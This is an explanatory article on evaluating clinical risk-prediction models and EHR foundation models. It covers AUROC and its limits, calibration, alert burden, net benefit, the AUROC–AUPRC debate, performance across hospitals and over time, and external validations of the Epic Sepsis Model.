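Suppose a model correctly estimates one patient's risk at 2% and another's at 0.2%, and simulates 50 futures for each, as Pang and colleagues did. The higher-risk patient has no event in any of the 50 futures 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and the lower-risk patient has none 90% of the time. The higher-risk patient gets the higher score 60% of the time, the two tie 36% of the time, and the order is wrong 4% of the time. If ties count as half, the simulation ranks the patients correctly only about 78% of the time, even though both of the model's risk estimates are exact.

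| Risks of the two patients | Correct with 50 futures | Correct with 500 futures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 2% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% and 0.2% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 0.2% and 0.02% | 54% | 78% |

A model needs about ten times as many futures to rank patients equally well for an event that is ten times rarer. The loss in AUROC can be smaller than in the table, because many patients who have a rare event may come from a small group at much higher risk.

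Pang and colleagues' results show no steady increase in the loss as events become less common. They tested a version of their network without its special training on time intervals in two ways, by simulation and by training a simple classifier on its output:

| Event | Prevalence | Simulation | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission of patients with heart failure | 25.7% | 0.668 | 0.679 |
| Heart failure after a diabetes diagnosis | 10.0% | 0.787 | 0.831 |
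| Bypass surgery after a diagnosis of coronary artery disease | 4.3% | 0.900 | 0.906 |

None of these events is rare enough for ties to dominate. The classifier also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of each event. The simulation was tested on a random sample of 5,000 patients per task.

EveryQuery avoids ties of this kind by producing a probability directly, so its AUROC lead over the simulating model that Chandak and colleagues tested should grow as events become rarer. For death within a year, however, the lead was no larger among general outpatients, of whom 1.0% died, than among those with heart failure, of whom 4.9% died (0.066 and 0.073). For discharge from intensive care, the lead was larger over one day (0.234) than over seven (0.072), and fewer patients are discharged within the shorter period. But discharge within a day is still fairly common, so ties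 are probably not the main reason for the difference. The simulating model may instead be poor at predicting when patients will leave.

Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by generating more futures with the same model. If ties are lowering the AUROC, it should rise, as Comet's did for rare new diseases. If the AUROC stays the same, the model's predictions are causing the low score.

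## Predicted risks, alerts and the value of acting on them

If a software error divides all of a well-calibrated model's predicted risks by ten, the AUROC doesn't change, but 20% of the patients with a displayed risk of 2% will have the event. A ranking is enough to choose the 50 patients who most need a phone call, but a decision that depends on the size of the risk also requires well-calibrated risks.

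### Calibration curves and recalibration

To check calibration, researchers sort patients by predicted risk and divide them into groups, often ten of equal size. In each group, they compare the mean predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. Plotting that share against the mean predicted risk gives a calibration curve. If the predicted risks are correct, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the predicted risks are too low, and points below it mean they are too high.

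Two numbers can summarise the curve. Researchers fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted odds:

ln(odds of the event) = a + b × ln(predicted odds),

where the odds for a risk p are p / (1 − p). With correct risks, a is 0 and b is 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when researchers fix b at 1, and a negative intercept means that the risks are too high overall. The calibration slope is b. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This often happens when a model has learned accidental patterns in its training data.

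Recalibration uses the same equation to correct the risks. If a is −0.69 and b is 1, the correction halves everyone's odds, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 11%. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a risk of 10% becomes 25% and a risk of 90% becomes 75%. Neither correction changes how patients rank by risk, so the AUROC stays the same.

Predicted risks also need correcting if they come from an artificial mix of patients. In a sample where half the patients are positive, a risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If the real prevalence is 1%, the odds are 99 times lower and the risk is 8%. PRISM's test had such a mix, so a far larger share of alerts would be correct there than in an emergency department.

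A model's calibration can be good on average but poor for a particular group of patients. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of PREDICT, which estimates the prognosis of women with breast cancer. PREDICT was miscalibrated for young women whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes and who had received no systemic treatment, such as chemotherapy.

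### Calibration of EHR foundation models

Few developers of EHR foundation models report calibration. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) lists the evaluations of 16 published models. Fifteen of these evaluations include discrimination, but only two, those of CEHR-BERT and MOTOR, include calibration.

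Calibration reporting is better, though still poor, for models that predict heart attacks, strokes and other diseases of narrowed arteries. Liu, Arena and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, reviewed 101 of these models, mostly traditional machine-learning ones. For 59 (58%), the published study reported no interpretable measure of calibration, such as a curve, an intercept or a slope. They did not accept a Brier score alone, which is reasonable because the score combines miscalibration with other sources of error.

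#### Comet's visit counts

Comet is not among the 16 models. Waxler and colleagues published calibration curves for it, but only for the number of visits a patient would have in the next year. They simulated 25 futures for each of 20,000 patients and used the share of futures with a given outcome, such as no emergency visit, as its predicted probability. They also calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed shares across groups of patients. For Comet-L, it ranged from 0.004 for three or more hospital admissions to 0.051, or about five percentage points, for one or two office visits.

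These errors are fairly small, but two features of the test limit what we can conclude from them. The test included only patients who had another visit more than a year after the index time, so it excluded everyone who died during that year. A hospital could not exclude those patients in advance. Using only 25 simulated futures per patient also adds some error, because some patients will have an event that appears in none of their simulations.

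The researchers compared how often each diagnosis code appeared in the simulated and real years across all patients, and they describe the agreement as strong. On their logarithmic measure, the typical discrepancy was a factor of about 1.9 for diagnoses and 1.6 for drugs, though rare codes may account for part of this. Even perfect agreement would show only that the average risk was right, not whether patients with a predicted 20% risk of heart failure develop it 20% of the time.

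#### Better ranking with worse risks

Jeanselme and colleagues tested six foundation models themselves on 14 tasks. They trained each model on the records of Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, then left it unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its output for each task. For comparison, they used the best of four conventional models, two logistic regressions and two sets of boosted trees. The table gives averages over the tasks for MOTOR, the foundation model with the best discrimination:

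| Labelled training data | Model | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | MOTOR | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Large | Best conventional model | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Small | MOTOR | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Small | Best conventional model | 0.63 | 0.04 |

With little labelled data, MOTOR ranked patients better but had twice the calibration error. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may not preserve how common each condition is. Overfitting is another possible cause, because the logistic regression had 768 inputs per patient and few examples. Recalibration might correct the predicted risks, but it also needs labelled patients, who are scarce here.

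The difference can persist with more data. For new high blood pressure, MOTOR had an AUROC of 0.774 and an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.731 and 0.012 for the best conventional model. MOTOR had a slightly better Brier score (0.083 against 0.085), so its better ranking outweighed its larger calibration error on that measure.

A low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration when a disease is rare. All seven entries for coeliac disease had an ECE of 0.000 to three decimal places, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.581 to 0.789. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and a model predicts twice the true risk for everyone, its ECE is only 0.001, because the predicted and observed rates are both close to zero. The calibration intercept would reveal the error because it compares odds rather than percentage points.

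### False alerts at different prevalences

Hospitals often turn predicted risks into alerts, for example by notifying a nurse whenever a patient's risk passes a threshold. The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The false positive rate is the share of negatives who trigger an alert, or 1 − specificity. AUROC does not determine it, because models with the same AUROC can have ROC curves of different shapes. As an example, we can again assume that the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width.

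With an AUROC of 0.90, the means of the curves are 1.81 standard deviations apart. To catch 80% of positives, the threshold must be 0.84 standard deviations below the positives' mean, which is 0.97 above the negatives' mean. About 17% of negatives score higher than that. The table shows what happens when a hospital applies this alert to 10,000 patients:

| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV | Alerts per correct alert |
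|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,656 | 0.5% | 208 |
| 1% | 80 | 1,641 | 5% | 22 |
| 5% | 400 | 1,575 | 20% | 5 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,326 | 55% | 2 |

AUROC, sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row. At a prevalence of 20%, more than half of the alerts are correct. At 1%, staff would have to respond to about 22 alerts to reach one patient who will have the event, and might well start to ignore the alerts.

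A higher AUROC reduces false alerts, but for a rare event it must be very high before most alerts are correct. At 1% prevalence and the same sensitivity, raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the false alerts from 1,641 to about 680 and increases the PPV from 5% to 11%. An AUROC of 0.99 would bring the PPV to about 53%, roughly the same as an AUROC of 0.90 at 20% prevalence. Many diagnosis codes in large benchmarks have a prevalence below 1%, so most alerts for them can be false despite their very high AUROCs.

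### Net benefit

A PPV of 5% may be perfectly acceptable if the response to an alert is a second look at the chart, but not if it is an operation. Net benefit takes this difference into account. It starts from the threshold probability p, the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. If treating a patient who will have the event brings a benefit B, and treating one who won't causes a harm H, then at this risk

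p × B = (1 − p) × H, so H / B = p / (1 − p).

Someone who would act at a 5% risk, but not below it, is therefore treating one false positive as 1/19 as bad as one true positive is good. Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract the false positives from the true positives:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. An alert rule is better than that only if its PPV is above p.

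In the example with 1% prevalence, the PPV is 4.6% before rounding. The alert is therefore slightly worse than flagging nobody if action is worthwhile only above a 5% risk, but better if action is worthwhile above 2%. The problem in the first case is the cut-off rather than the model. The next table compares the net benefit of several rules for the same 10,000 patients, measured in true positives per 10,000. It assumes that the predicted risks are correct.

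| Rule | True positives | False positives | Net benefit, p = 5% | Net benefit, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 100 | 9,900 | −421 | −102 |
| Flag enough to catch 80% of positives | 80 | 1,641 | −6 | 47 |
| Flag predicted risks of 2% or more | 70 | 968 | 19 | 50 |
| Flag predicted risks of 5% or more | 50 | 343 | 32 | 43 |

A different cut-off does better in both cases. If action is worthwhile above a 5% risk, the hospital should flag patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%, although this catches only half of the positives. Compared with flagging nobody, this is as good as finding 32 positives with no false alarms. If action is worthwhile above a 2% risk, moving the cut-off to 2% improves the net benefit only slightly, from 47 to 50.

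In the same example, poor calibration can lower the net benefit while the AUROC stays at 0.90. If all the risks were divided by ten, a hospital that flagged displayed risks of 5% or more would reach only patients whose true risk was at least 50%. It would catch about 5 of the 100 positives, and the net benefit would fall from 32 to 5. If the predicted odds were instead ten times too high, the same rule would flag almost 3,000 patients and the net benefit would be about −63, which is worse than having no model.

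Doctors and patients may disagree about the threshold, so researchers usually calculate the model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot it alongside the net benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody, a method called decision curve analysis. A hospital can then check whether the model is the best option across the thresholds its doctors consider reasonable. The calculation relies on the doctors' assumption about how well the action works, and it leaves out the cost of running the model unless analysts subtract that separately.

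Of the 101 cardiovascular models that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 50 had no assessment of this kind.

### The dispute over AUPRC

The alert example also explains why many researchers distrust AUROC for rare events. AUROC can be 0.90 at a prevalence of either 1% or 20%, even though the share of correct alerts differs by a factor of more than ten. AUPRC, the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity, reflects this difference. One can estimate it by going down the ranked list of patients and averaging the PPV at each positive.

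Ranked from highest to lowest score, the seven patients from the start are positive, negative, positive, negative, positive, negative and negative. The PPV is 1 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, so the AUPRC, their mean, is 0.76. With ten copies of each negative, the AUPRC falls to 0.43, while the AUROC stays at 0.75.

Waxler and colleagues rely on this argument when they present Comet's predictions of first diagnoses, none of which affected more than 1.5% of patients. They note that researchers more commonly use AUPRC when positives are so rare. The choice matters here, because the two measures favour different models:

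| First diagnosis within two years | Prevalence | AUROC: separate model | AUROC: Comet-L | AUPRC: separate model | AUPRC: Comet-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 1.1% | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| Heart failure | 1.3% | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.125 | 0.184 |
| Dementia | 0.6% | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| Asthma | 0.8% | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.3% | 0.822 | 0.801 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
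| Heart attack | 1.0% | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.063 | 0.092 |

Comet-L has the higher AUROC on one task and the higher AUPRC on all six.

#### Which mistakes each measure counts

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that AUPRC is generally the better measure for rare events. Their argument begins by writing both measures in the same form:

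AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of patients flagged)

FPR is the false positive rate, and both averages use each positive patient's score in turn as the threshold. AUROC gives every false positive the same weight. AUPRC divides the FPR by the share of patients flagged, so a false positive counts for more near the top of the list, where the model has flagged few patients.

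The ranking of the seven patients contains two mistakes between neighbours, a negative just above the second positive and another just above the third. Correcting either one raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. Correcting the higher mistake raises the AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, but correcting the lower one raises it only to 0.81. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting a mistake of this kind raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but raises the AUPRC more when it occurs higher in the ranking.

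They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, whatever the prevalence. Researchers comparing models without a particular use in mind have no reason to value one correction over another, so AUROC is the natural choice. If missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, the mistakes near the bottom of the list matter most, but AUPRC emphasises those near the top. AUPRC fits when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern.

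This explains how Comet-L can have a lower AUROC than the separate models but a higher AUPRC. It probably ranks patients better than they do near the top of the list and worse further down. Ties at a predicted risk of zero may contribute, since they lower AUROC but have little effect on AUPRC. A clinic with room for the 50 patients at highest risk might therefore prefer Comet-L, while a programme that wants to rule out the half of the population at lowest risk might prefer the separate models.

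#### Groups with different prevalence

The objection about fairness comes from another proof. Suppose the event is much rarer in one of two patient groups. If the model is calibrated in that group and the event is rare enough there, the single ranking correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two patients from the other group. Choosing models by AUPRC can therefore improve predictions for the group where the event is more common while neglecting the group where it is rare.

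McDermott and colleagues tested this in simulations of two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly selected changes that raised the overall AUROC, the AUROC improved in both groups. When they selected by AUPRC, the higher-prevalence group gained far more. In one version of the AUPRC simulation, where each step reshuffled scores at random and kept the best of 15 results, the lower-prevalence group's AUROC fell.

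The evidence from real data is less clear. The researchers trained boosted trees on four public datasets, including one from MIMIC, and compared groups by sex and race. When prevalence differed substantially between groups, a high AUPRC was more strongly associated with an advantage for the higher-prevalence group than a high AUROC was. When prevalence was similar, the results were mixed. The harm is therefore a possible rather than certain result of using AUPRC, and the simplest way to check for it is to report results for each group.

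McDermott and colleagues show that an outcome's rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC over AUROC when comparing models. The original complaint that AUROC does not measure alert burden still stands. AUPRC does not measure it directly either, because it averages over many thresholds and a hospital will use only one. The PPV and the number of alerts at that threshold are direct measures of the burden.

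AUPRC is also hard to compare across diagnoses because its chance level equals the prevalence of each diagnosis. A score of 0.18 is about 14 times the chance level for heart failure in Comet's test but would be worse than chance for a condition that affects 20% of patients. An average AUPRC over hundreds of codes therefore depends heavily on how common the codes are.

Both views persist. Comet's developers defended AUPRC for rare diseases a year after this reply, while the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues includes AUROC but not AUPRC among the measures every study should report.

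### Cancer predictions compared with screening criteria

Hospitals already have ways to decide whom to test, so a new model should be compared with those methods as well as with chance. Park, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, made this comparison for eight cancers, using data from All of Us, a large US research programme that combines EHRs with genetic data and surveys. Their main model was a set of boosted trees that used only diagnoses recorded at least a year before the cancer was found.

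For each existing criterion, such as carrying a risky gene variant, they measured what share of people it selects (its coverage). They then let the model select the same share and compared the two groups by lift:

Lift = prevalence in the selected group / prevalence in everyone = sensitivity / coverage

A lift of 5 means cancer is five times as common in the selected group as in the whole population. The last two columns show each group's share of all cancers, calculated with the second form of the equation. These shares are approximate because the published coverage figures are rounded.

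| Cancer and criterion | Coverage | Lift: criterion | Lift: model | Cancers found: criterion | Cancers found: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: *BRCA* variant | 0.4% | 5.90 | 21.6 | 2% | 9% |
| Pancreas: risky gene variant | 1% | 4.71 | 15.3 | 5% | 15% |
| Stomach: family history of it | 1% | 6.64 | 4.43 | 7% | 4% |
| Liver: hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 15.9 | 22.2 | 48% | 67% |
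| Lung: smoking history and age 50–80 | 23% | 2.59 | 2.89 | 60% | 66% |
| Prostate: age 55–69 | 30% | 1.84 | 2.95 | 55% | 89% |
| Breast: age 40–74 | 64% | 1.32 | 1.44 | 84% | 92% |
| Colorectal: age 45 or over | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 | 89% | 88% |

The model's advantage is largest over gene variants, which few people carry and which account for few cancers. The model has little or no advantage over the age and smoking rules for breast, lung and colorectal cancer. Park and colleagues summarise their results as a three- to six-fold improvement over traditional risk factors, but the model's lift was at least three times as high in only 9 of their 27 comparisons, none of which involved a rule based only on age, smoking or both.

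This is partly because a rule that selects 64% of people cannot have a lift above 1/0.64, or 1.56, even if it finds every cancer. No model could therefore have improved much on the age rule for colorectal cancer at that coverage. For such cancers, it is more useful to ask whether a model could find as many cases while selecting fewer people.

The comparison may also understate what EHR models can do. The main model matched the age rule for colorectal cancer without using age as an input. Adding demographics, drugs and procedures raised its AUROC for that cancer from 0.774 to 0.818, but the researchers did not calculate the fuller model's lift. For prostate cancer, the comparison may instead overstate the model's lead. The researchers used the same control group for every cancer. If that group included women, the model could gain an advantage just by identifying men from their diagnoses, while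 the age rule selected both sexes.

For stomach cancer, the model did worse than family history, but the model's 95% interval runs from 0.81 to 8.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The pancreatic result shows how little AUROC can reveal about the patients at the top of a ranking. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance among cases and non-cases, the model's AUROC of 0.697 would correspond to a lift of about 5.5 among the top 1%. The observed lift was 15.3, with an interval of 9.5 to 21.2. The model probably identifies a small group of people at very high risk and ranks the rest poorly. A researcher who rejected models with an AUROC below 0.7 would have discarded it despite this high lift.

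A high lift doesn't show that testing is worthwhile. If one person in 1,000 develops pancreatic cancer over the period of interest, a lift of 15.3 means about 15 in 1,000 selected people do, so a programme would examine about 65 people for each cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the scans and biopsies do and whether earlier detection lengthens lives. Park and colleagues did not measure either, and they did not calculate net benefit.

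### Keeping AUROC as one measure among several

Van Calster and colleagues recommend four things for any model meant to support medical decisions: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for positives and negatives separately. Unlike a single number, the last plot can show, for example, that a few positives have very high scores while many others have scores similar to those of the negatives.

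One reason to keep AUROC on this list is that poor ranking is harder to repair than poor calibration. A hospital can correct predicted risks that are too high or too extreme by estimating two numbers from its own patients, but this correction won't fix patients ranked in the wrong order. AUROC also doesn't require a threshold and has the same chance level for every task. This makes it useful early on, when researchers are choosing which models to develop further and nobody has decided how a hospital would use them.

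The argument against using AUROC alone is that it does not show whether other evidence about a model is missing. Liu and colleagues checked 101 cardiovascular models for five gaps: no calibration, no external validation, no assessment of clinical utility, no clearly defined prediction horizon, and no code, calculator or other means of reproducing the model. Only three models had none. The number of gaps was almost unrelated to discrimination (rank correlation −0.08), and models in the top quarter for discrimination (0.833 or more) were not clearly different from the others. The reviewers caution that this does not prove there is no relationship.

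Wang and colleagues likewise advise against using a model with a high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit, at least until it is recalibrated or updated.

The full list is hard to apply to a benchmark with 1,428 diagnoses. Researchers could calculate a calibration intercept and slope for every code with enough positives, but net benefit requires a threshold probability, which can't be set for the many discharge codes that have no obvious action to take. AUROC is a reasonable way to survey so many tasks. A hospital that wants to use the model for one of them, such as warning of kidney injury, also needs a calibration curve at the real prevalence, the number of alerts per day, and the net benefit at the risk where its doctors would act.

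## Other hospitals, patient groups and effects on care

External validation means testing a model on patients from an institution or source that supplied none of its training data. A hospital considering a model needs such a test, preferably on its own patients, because the model's AUROC and calibration may be different there. They can also differ between patient groups and change once clinicians act on the predictions.

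### Why a model scores differently elsewhere

Case mix alone can change an AUROC by 0.10, as it did when EveryQuery predicted deaths among outpatients with heart failure instead of all outpatients. Hospitals also differ in how they code, test and treat their patients.

A model can only use codes that appeared in its training data. *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability* compares the records of two hospitals. Of the 9,559 diagnosis codes, drug names and laboratory codes in the first hospital's training data, 4,284 (45%) did not occur at the second. The overlap was smallest for drug names, with 531 of 1,311 occurring at both. When the researchers grouped the codes and names into 805 broader categories, every category occurred at both hospitals.

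Missing tests can prevent a model from giving a usable score. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model needs a complete blood count to give a reliable score during a patient's first hour. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The study's AUROCs don't cover these patients, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at the University of Michigan.

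Treatment practice matters most when the label is a clinician's decision. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, trained a network on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a Boston hospital, and tested it at the University of Chicago Medical Center. The model used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict four outcomes. They first left the network unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its output on Boston patients. They then trained the whole network on the Boston outcomes, and finally trained it further on 5% of the Chicago patients.

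| Outcome | Boston, first method | Chicago, first method | Chicago, whole network trained in Boston | Chicago, with further local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later admission to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

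The AUROC for death, which is the same event in both cities, barely fell. The AUROC for admission to intensive care fell almost to chance, although roughly 5% of eligible patients were admitted at each hospital. Burkhart and colleagues point out that such admissions depend on local policies and free beds, which may not appear in the record. Local training recovered most of the loss for intensive care and ventilation, but slightly lowered the other two AUROCs.

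Recording habits may have contributed too. The average Chicago record had about four times as many first-day entries as the average Boston record (405 against 97). In Boston, the stays that a separate program flagged as unusual had very long records, and 87% of those patients were in intensive care on the first day. In Chicago, even ordinary stays had long records. If the network had learned to treat a long record as a sign of severe illness, it would have been wrong about many Chicago patients. The study did not test this explanation. It also can't separate the effect of the hospital from that of the pandemic, because the Boston data end in 2019 and the Chicago data start in March 2020.

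### Adapting a model to a new hospital

Shafiq and colleagues trained PRISM, their language-model system, on emergency visits in Boston and tested it on MC-MED, a collection of emergency visits to Stanford from 2020 to 2022. The test covered 306 tasks and 3,588 patients. MC-MED has only one ECG lead per visit, so the researchers copied it into all 12 of PRISM's ECG inputs.

| Tasks | PRISM, no local training | Boosted trees, trained locally | PRISM, with local training |
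|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (297) | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| Deterioration (4) | 0.711 | 0.751 | 0.769 |
| Intensive care (1) | 0.819 | 0.892 | 0.883 |
| Death (4) | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| **Mean of the four groups** | **0.784** | **0.823** | **0.861** |

PRISM did worse overall than boosted trees trained on Stanford's own visits until it was also trained on Stanford data. It then scored 0.038 higher than the trees, with more than nine tenths of that lead coming from the diagnosis tasks. This is probably partly because many diagnoses had few examples at Stanford, and PRISM had already been trained on more of them in Boston. A hospital that only wanted to predict deterioration, intensive care or death would have gained little by using PRISM instead of the trees.

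PRISM's mean AUROC fell from 0.909 in Boston to 0.784 at Stanford. The Stanford test also had poorer ECG input and a different selection of tasks, so the drop cannot be attributed to the change of hospital alone. Replacing the Boston visits that PRISM looks up with Stanford visits, without any training, raised the Stanford mean only to 0.786.

Earlier results on moving models between hospitals were more encouraging. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested CLMBR, the network pretrained on Stanford records, at a children's hospital in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV. With only a simple classifier trained on its output for each of eight tasks, CLMBR reached a mean AUROC of 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 on MIMIC-IV. Locally trained boosted trees reached 0.855 and 0.807, but neither difference was statistically significant. Continuing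 the network's pretraining on local records raised its means to 0.901 and 0.848, significantly above the trees. The adapted network needed only 128 labelled examples per task to match trees trained on all the data.

Jeanselme and colleagues later got a worse result when they moved a different network from Stanford to Columbia. Although they trained the classifiers locally, the network scored below both a copy pretrained at Columbia and the best conventional model. Columbia's records averaged 118.4 distinct events per patient per year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford. The local models were also stronger, having trained on up to 100,000 labelled examples per task, whereas Guo and colleagues had about 40,000 patients at each site. A network from another hospital may therefore help most where local data are scarce, but Jeanselme and colleagues moved only one network, which is too few to confirm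 this.

A model's AUROC in its original hospital system is a poor guide to how well it will perform elsewhere. *DeLLiriuM* compares 13 models that predict delirium in intensive care. On patients from the original hospital system, a neural network and the paper's own language model had nearly equal AUROCs, at 0.845 and 0.848. On patients from two outside datasets, the neural network's AUROC fell to 0.717 and the language model's to 0.825.

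A single external test may not be enough to show how well a model works in other hospitals. The AUROC of *PANCDetect*, a model that predicts pancreatic cancer from insurance claims and other records, was 0.793 for short-term prediction in one outside hospital network. In another health system, it was at most 0.711.

### Ranking and calibration over time

A higher event rate at a new hospital can make a model's predicted risks wrong without changing its AUROC. If sepsis affects 20% of patients there instead of 10%, but the distribution of scores is unchanged both among patients with sepsis and among those without, each patient's true odds of sepsis are 2.25 times the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% then has a true risk of 20%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of 49%.

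Calibration can also worsen within one hospital system over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. Their discrimination remained stable, but their calibration got worse as the event rate and the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changed.

AUROC can also fall while calibration barely changes. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied a risk model at later and later dates after people entered the study. The C-statistic, a version of AUROC for events that can happen at different times, fell from 0.863 to 0.838 in women and from 0.845 to 0.814 in men, while calibration worsened only slightly. Ranking probably got worse because high-risk people had their events early and left the cohort, and the remaining people were healthier and harder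 to rank. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem with the kidney models, and might have replaced this model even though its predicted risks were still nearly correct.

Some changes in health records are abrupt, such as American hospitals' switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that predictions from diagnosis codes had been getting slightly worse over time, then became significantly worse after the switch.

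Pretraining on many records may partly protect models against change over time. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on the records of up to 1.8 million patients and concluded that this made predictions more robust to such change. The later results from Chicago suggest that pretraining has limits. Both the hospital and the period changed, and the network did not predict intensive care admissions well until the researchers trained it on local patients.

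### The Epic Sepsis Model

#### The first version

Epic, the company behind Comet, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, who later led the four-system study, and other University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of the sepsis model. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, its AUROC was 0.63. The model produced an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Among the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

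The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

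Researchers compared the Epic sepsis model's performance across nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters, as the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

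Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the model's performance came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and compared the Epic model with a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders:

| Predictions included | Epic model: AUROC | Epic model: PPV | Epic model: sensitivity | Simple model: AUROC |
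|---|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% | – |
| Before patients met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% | 0.60 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% | 0.51 |

The AUROC of 0.87 has no clinical value because it includes predictions made after patients had met the criteria. The Epic model was little help before clinicians suspected sepsis. However, the simple model's AUROC also fell, by 0.09, so much of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 may be because less information is available early in a stay. The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics, so the remaining 0.06 is consistent with the researchers' view that it relied on clinicians' orders.

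Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other workflows and had reported benefits to patients.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, based on boosted trees, that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

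Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters just after it had gone live at four health systems, each of which had tuned it beforehand. Epic itself had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. For the comparison, the researchers chose the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Sepsis | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Threshold | PPV |
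|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, the original version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, so the new version is clearly better. The new version's AUROC is nearly as high when only predictions made before clinicians' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture are counted.

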